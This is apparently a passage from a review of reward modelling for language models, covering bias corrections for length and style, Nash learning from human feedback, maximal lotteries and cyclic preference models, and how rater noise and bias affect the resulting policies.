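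Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing policies trained with and without the correction can distinguish the outcomes, provided that the comparison measures the change in true reward and in every other feature of concern. They recommend using best-of-N or a short training run with at least two unrelated starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. This test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures, and the true reward has to come from something checkable, such as factual accuracy.

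They also tested two published corrections with best-of-N on five reward models. One estimates how reward varies with length across a dataset and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different prompts were pooled. But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than the original correlation. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and one reward model's best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

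Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias. Five lowered the true reward in at least one setting, two of them in the team's own tests. Another 12 improved the trained policy, but their developers did not report enough about other features to rule out substitution. For the remaining 13, no one measured how the true reward changed after optimization. None of the 30 papers measured how confident the trained policy's answers were. Many of the methods may work well, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

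### Editing the reward model instead

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) correct several biases at once without retraining the reward model. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a response, they set each of these neurons to its median activity over a sample of 500 examples. This changes under 2% of the neurons.

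They then used corrected reward models to label preference data and trained language models on the labels with DPO. The table gives results for one combination, a 2-billion-parameter reward model and the language model Gemma 2 9B.

| Correction to the reward model | Change in response length | Exclamation marks per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 |
| Length penalty | −22% | 0.66 |
| Subtracting the length trend | −6% | 0.62 |
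| Editing neurons | −2% | 0.49 |

Both length corrections made exclamation marks more common, while the neuron edit did not. But the neuron edit hardly shortened the responses, so any side effect would probably have been smaller too. With a second reward model, the length penalty cut length by 17% without adding exclamation marks, so correcting length doesn't always have this side effect. The counts are small enough that chance could have affected these results.

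Checking the training labels would not have revealed this problem. Among pairs whose responses had different numbers of exclamation marks, the preferred response had more in 68% of cases without a correction. The length penalty reduced this to 59%, yet the language model trained on those labels used more exclamation marks. This is the gap between test data and trained policy that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

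Shinoda and colleagues also hoped that removing stylistic biases would make models more truthful. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of four settings and fell by 0.3 in the fourth. These changes are too small to conclude much from, but there was no large fall in accuracy like the one the length penalty caused in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

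### Policies for preferences that cycle

Remedies for cycles replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often raters prefer the first. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) then look for the policy with the best guaranteed win rate against any rival policy. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each produce a response and raters choose the winner.

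In the earlier 70% cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, a policy that produces the three responses with probabilities a, b and c has these win rates:

against A: 0.5 + 0.2(c − b)

against B: 0.5 + 0.2(a − c)

against C: 0.5 + 0.2(b − a)

The three brackets add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative and some response beats the policy more than half the time. All three are zero only when a = b = c, so the Nash policy produces each response a third of the time. This avoids the collapse onto one response that a slightly higher learned reward can cause.

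The preference model also avoids the problem that arises when some pairs are compared more often than others. It learns a separate win rate for each pair, so extra comparisons of a pair only make that pair's rate more precise.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that Nash learning implements the maximal lottery, a voting rule from 1965. The rule chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise picks at random with probabilities that no other lottery can beat. To test this, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. When the simulated raters' preferences formed a cycle, the model trained to imitate the lottery named each of three colours about 33% of the time, while the model trained on a learned reward always named the same one. With five raters like those in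 the earlier Condorcet example, the reward-trained model chose the compromise and the lottery model chose the majority's favourite.

Neither of these methods separates differences in quality from cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, predict the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′ as

r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic term(y, y′)

The first part is an ordinary reward difference. To calculate the second part, the model assigns each response a direction in space and combines the two directions so that swapping the responses reverses the sign. With equal rewards and three directions 120 degrees apart, the model can reproduce the 70% cycle exactly.

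Huang and colleagues tested the combined model on synthetic data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, plateaued, then rose towards 100%. We would expect 75% from a model that has learned that the fourth response wins but is still at chance on the three pairs in the cycle. The combined model left this plateau sooner than a model with only a cyclic term and ended up more accurate.

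On RewardBench 2, the combined model was more accurate than a Bradley–Terry model, scoring 57.6% against 55.9% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and 71.0% against 70.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. This is weak evidence that human preferences contain cycles. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model picks a correct answer over incorrect ones, so the improvement may come from the combined model's extra flexibility. The model also doesn't fully separate the reward from the cyclic term. The theory requires the directions to average to zero, but in one trained model they did not, which lets the cyclic term act partly as a second reward.

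### What noise and bias do to these policies

With unlimited labels, Nash learning handles uniform flips better than a reward model does. Flips multiply every majority's lead by 1 − 2ε. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy depends only on the relative sizes of those leads, so flips don't change it and training doesn't require knowing the flip rate.

With few labels, noise can look like a cycle and distort the Nash policy. Suppose raters truly prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and 11 of them label each pair. A beats B and B beats C, both by 7 to 4, but by chance C beats A by 6 to 5. The Nash policy for these labels produces A 43% of the time, B 14% and C, the worst response, 43%. A reward model fitted to the same labels still ranks A first because A has the most wins. If all three responses were equally likely at the start, its policy at β = 0.1 produces A 72% of the time and C only 6%. The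 reward model does better here because it assumes there are no cycles, and the raters' true preferences have none.

Flips can also cause errors in Huang and colleagues' transitive-plus-cyclic model, even with unlimited labels. As the HodgeRank example showed, flips can leave a remainder that no reward explains even when nobody's preferences cycle. The model would fit this remainder as cyclic preferences, so a developer who uses such a model should include the flip rate in the model's predictions.

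None of these methods removes a consistent bias. If raters choose the worse response 62% of the time because of its length, a preference model learns that rate correctly and the Nash policy produces the worse response every time. Huang and colleagues report that training with an earlier cyclic model tended to produce longer responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that raters may favour whichever response appears first. Their proof that the method still finds the maximal lottery assumes that raters with no preference choose at random.

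Inside a cycle, a bias toward one response can mainly increase how often the policy produces another. Suppose raters in the 70% cycle give A an extra credit of 0.5 for its formatting. A now beats B more often and loses to C less often. But the Nash policy produces A only 34% of the time, barely more than before, while C rises to 51% because it still beats A. If the credit grows to 0.9, A beats both rivals and the policy produces only A. Someone who looked for the bias by counting well-formatted responses could miss it until then.

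When preferences don't form a cycle, Nash learning doesn't protect minorities either. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that if 51% of raters prefer A and 49% prefer B, both Nash learning and reward maximization without a KL penalty always choose A. If two in a hundred raters switched from A to B, both would always choose B. They propose using the comparisons to estimate how many raters could have each response as their favourite, then choosing each response with a probability that reflects its support.

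A proportional policy, which gives each answer as often as raters prefer it, protects minority preferences that majority voting would erase, but it is more vulnerable to random error. Suppose every rater means to choose the correct drug dose over a wrong one, and 20% of the labels flip. Majority voting would almost always recover the correct dose, but an exactly proportional policy would give the wrong one 20% of the time.
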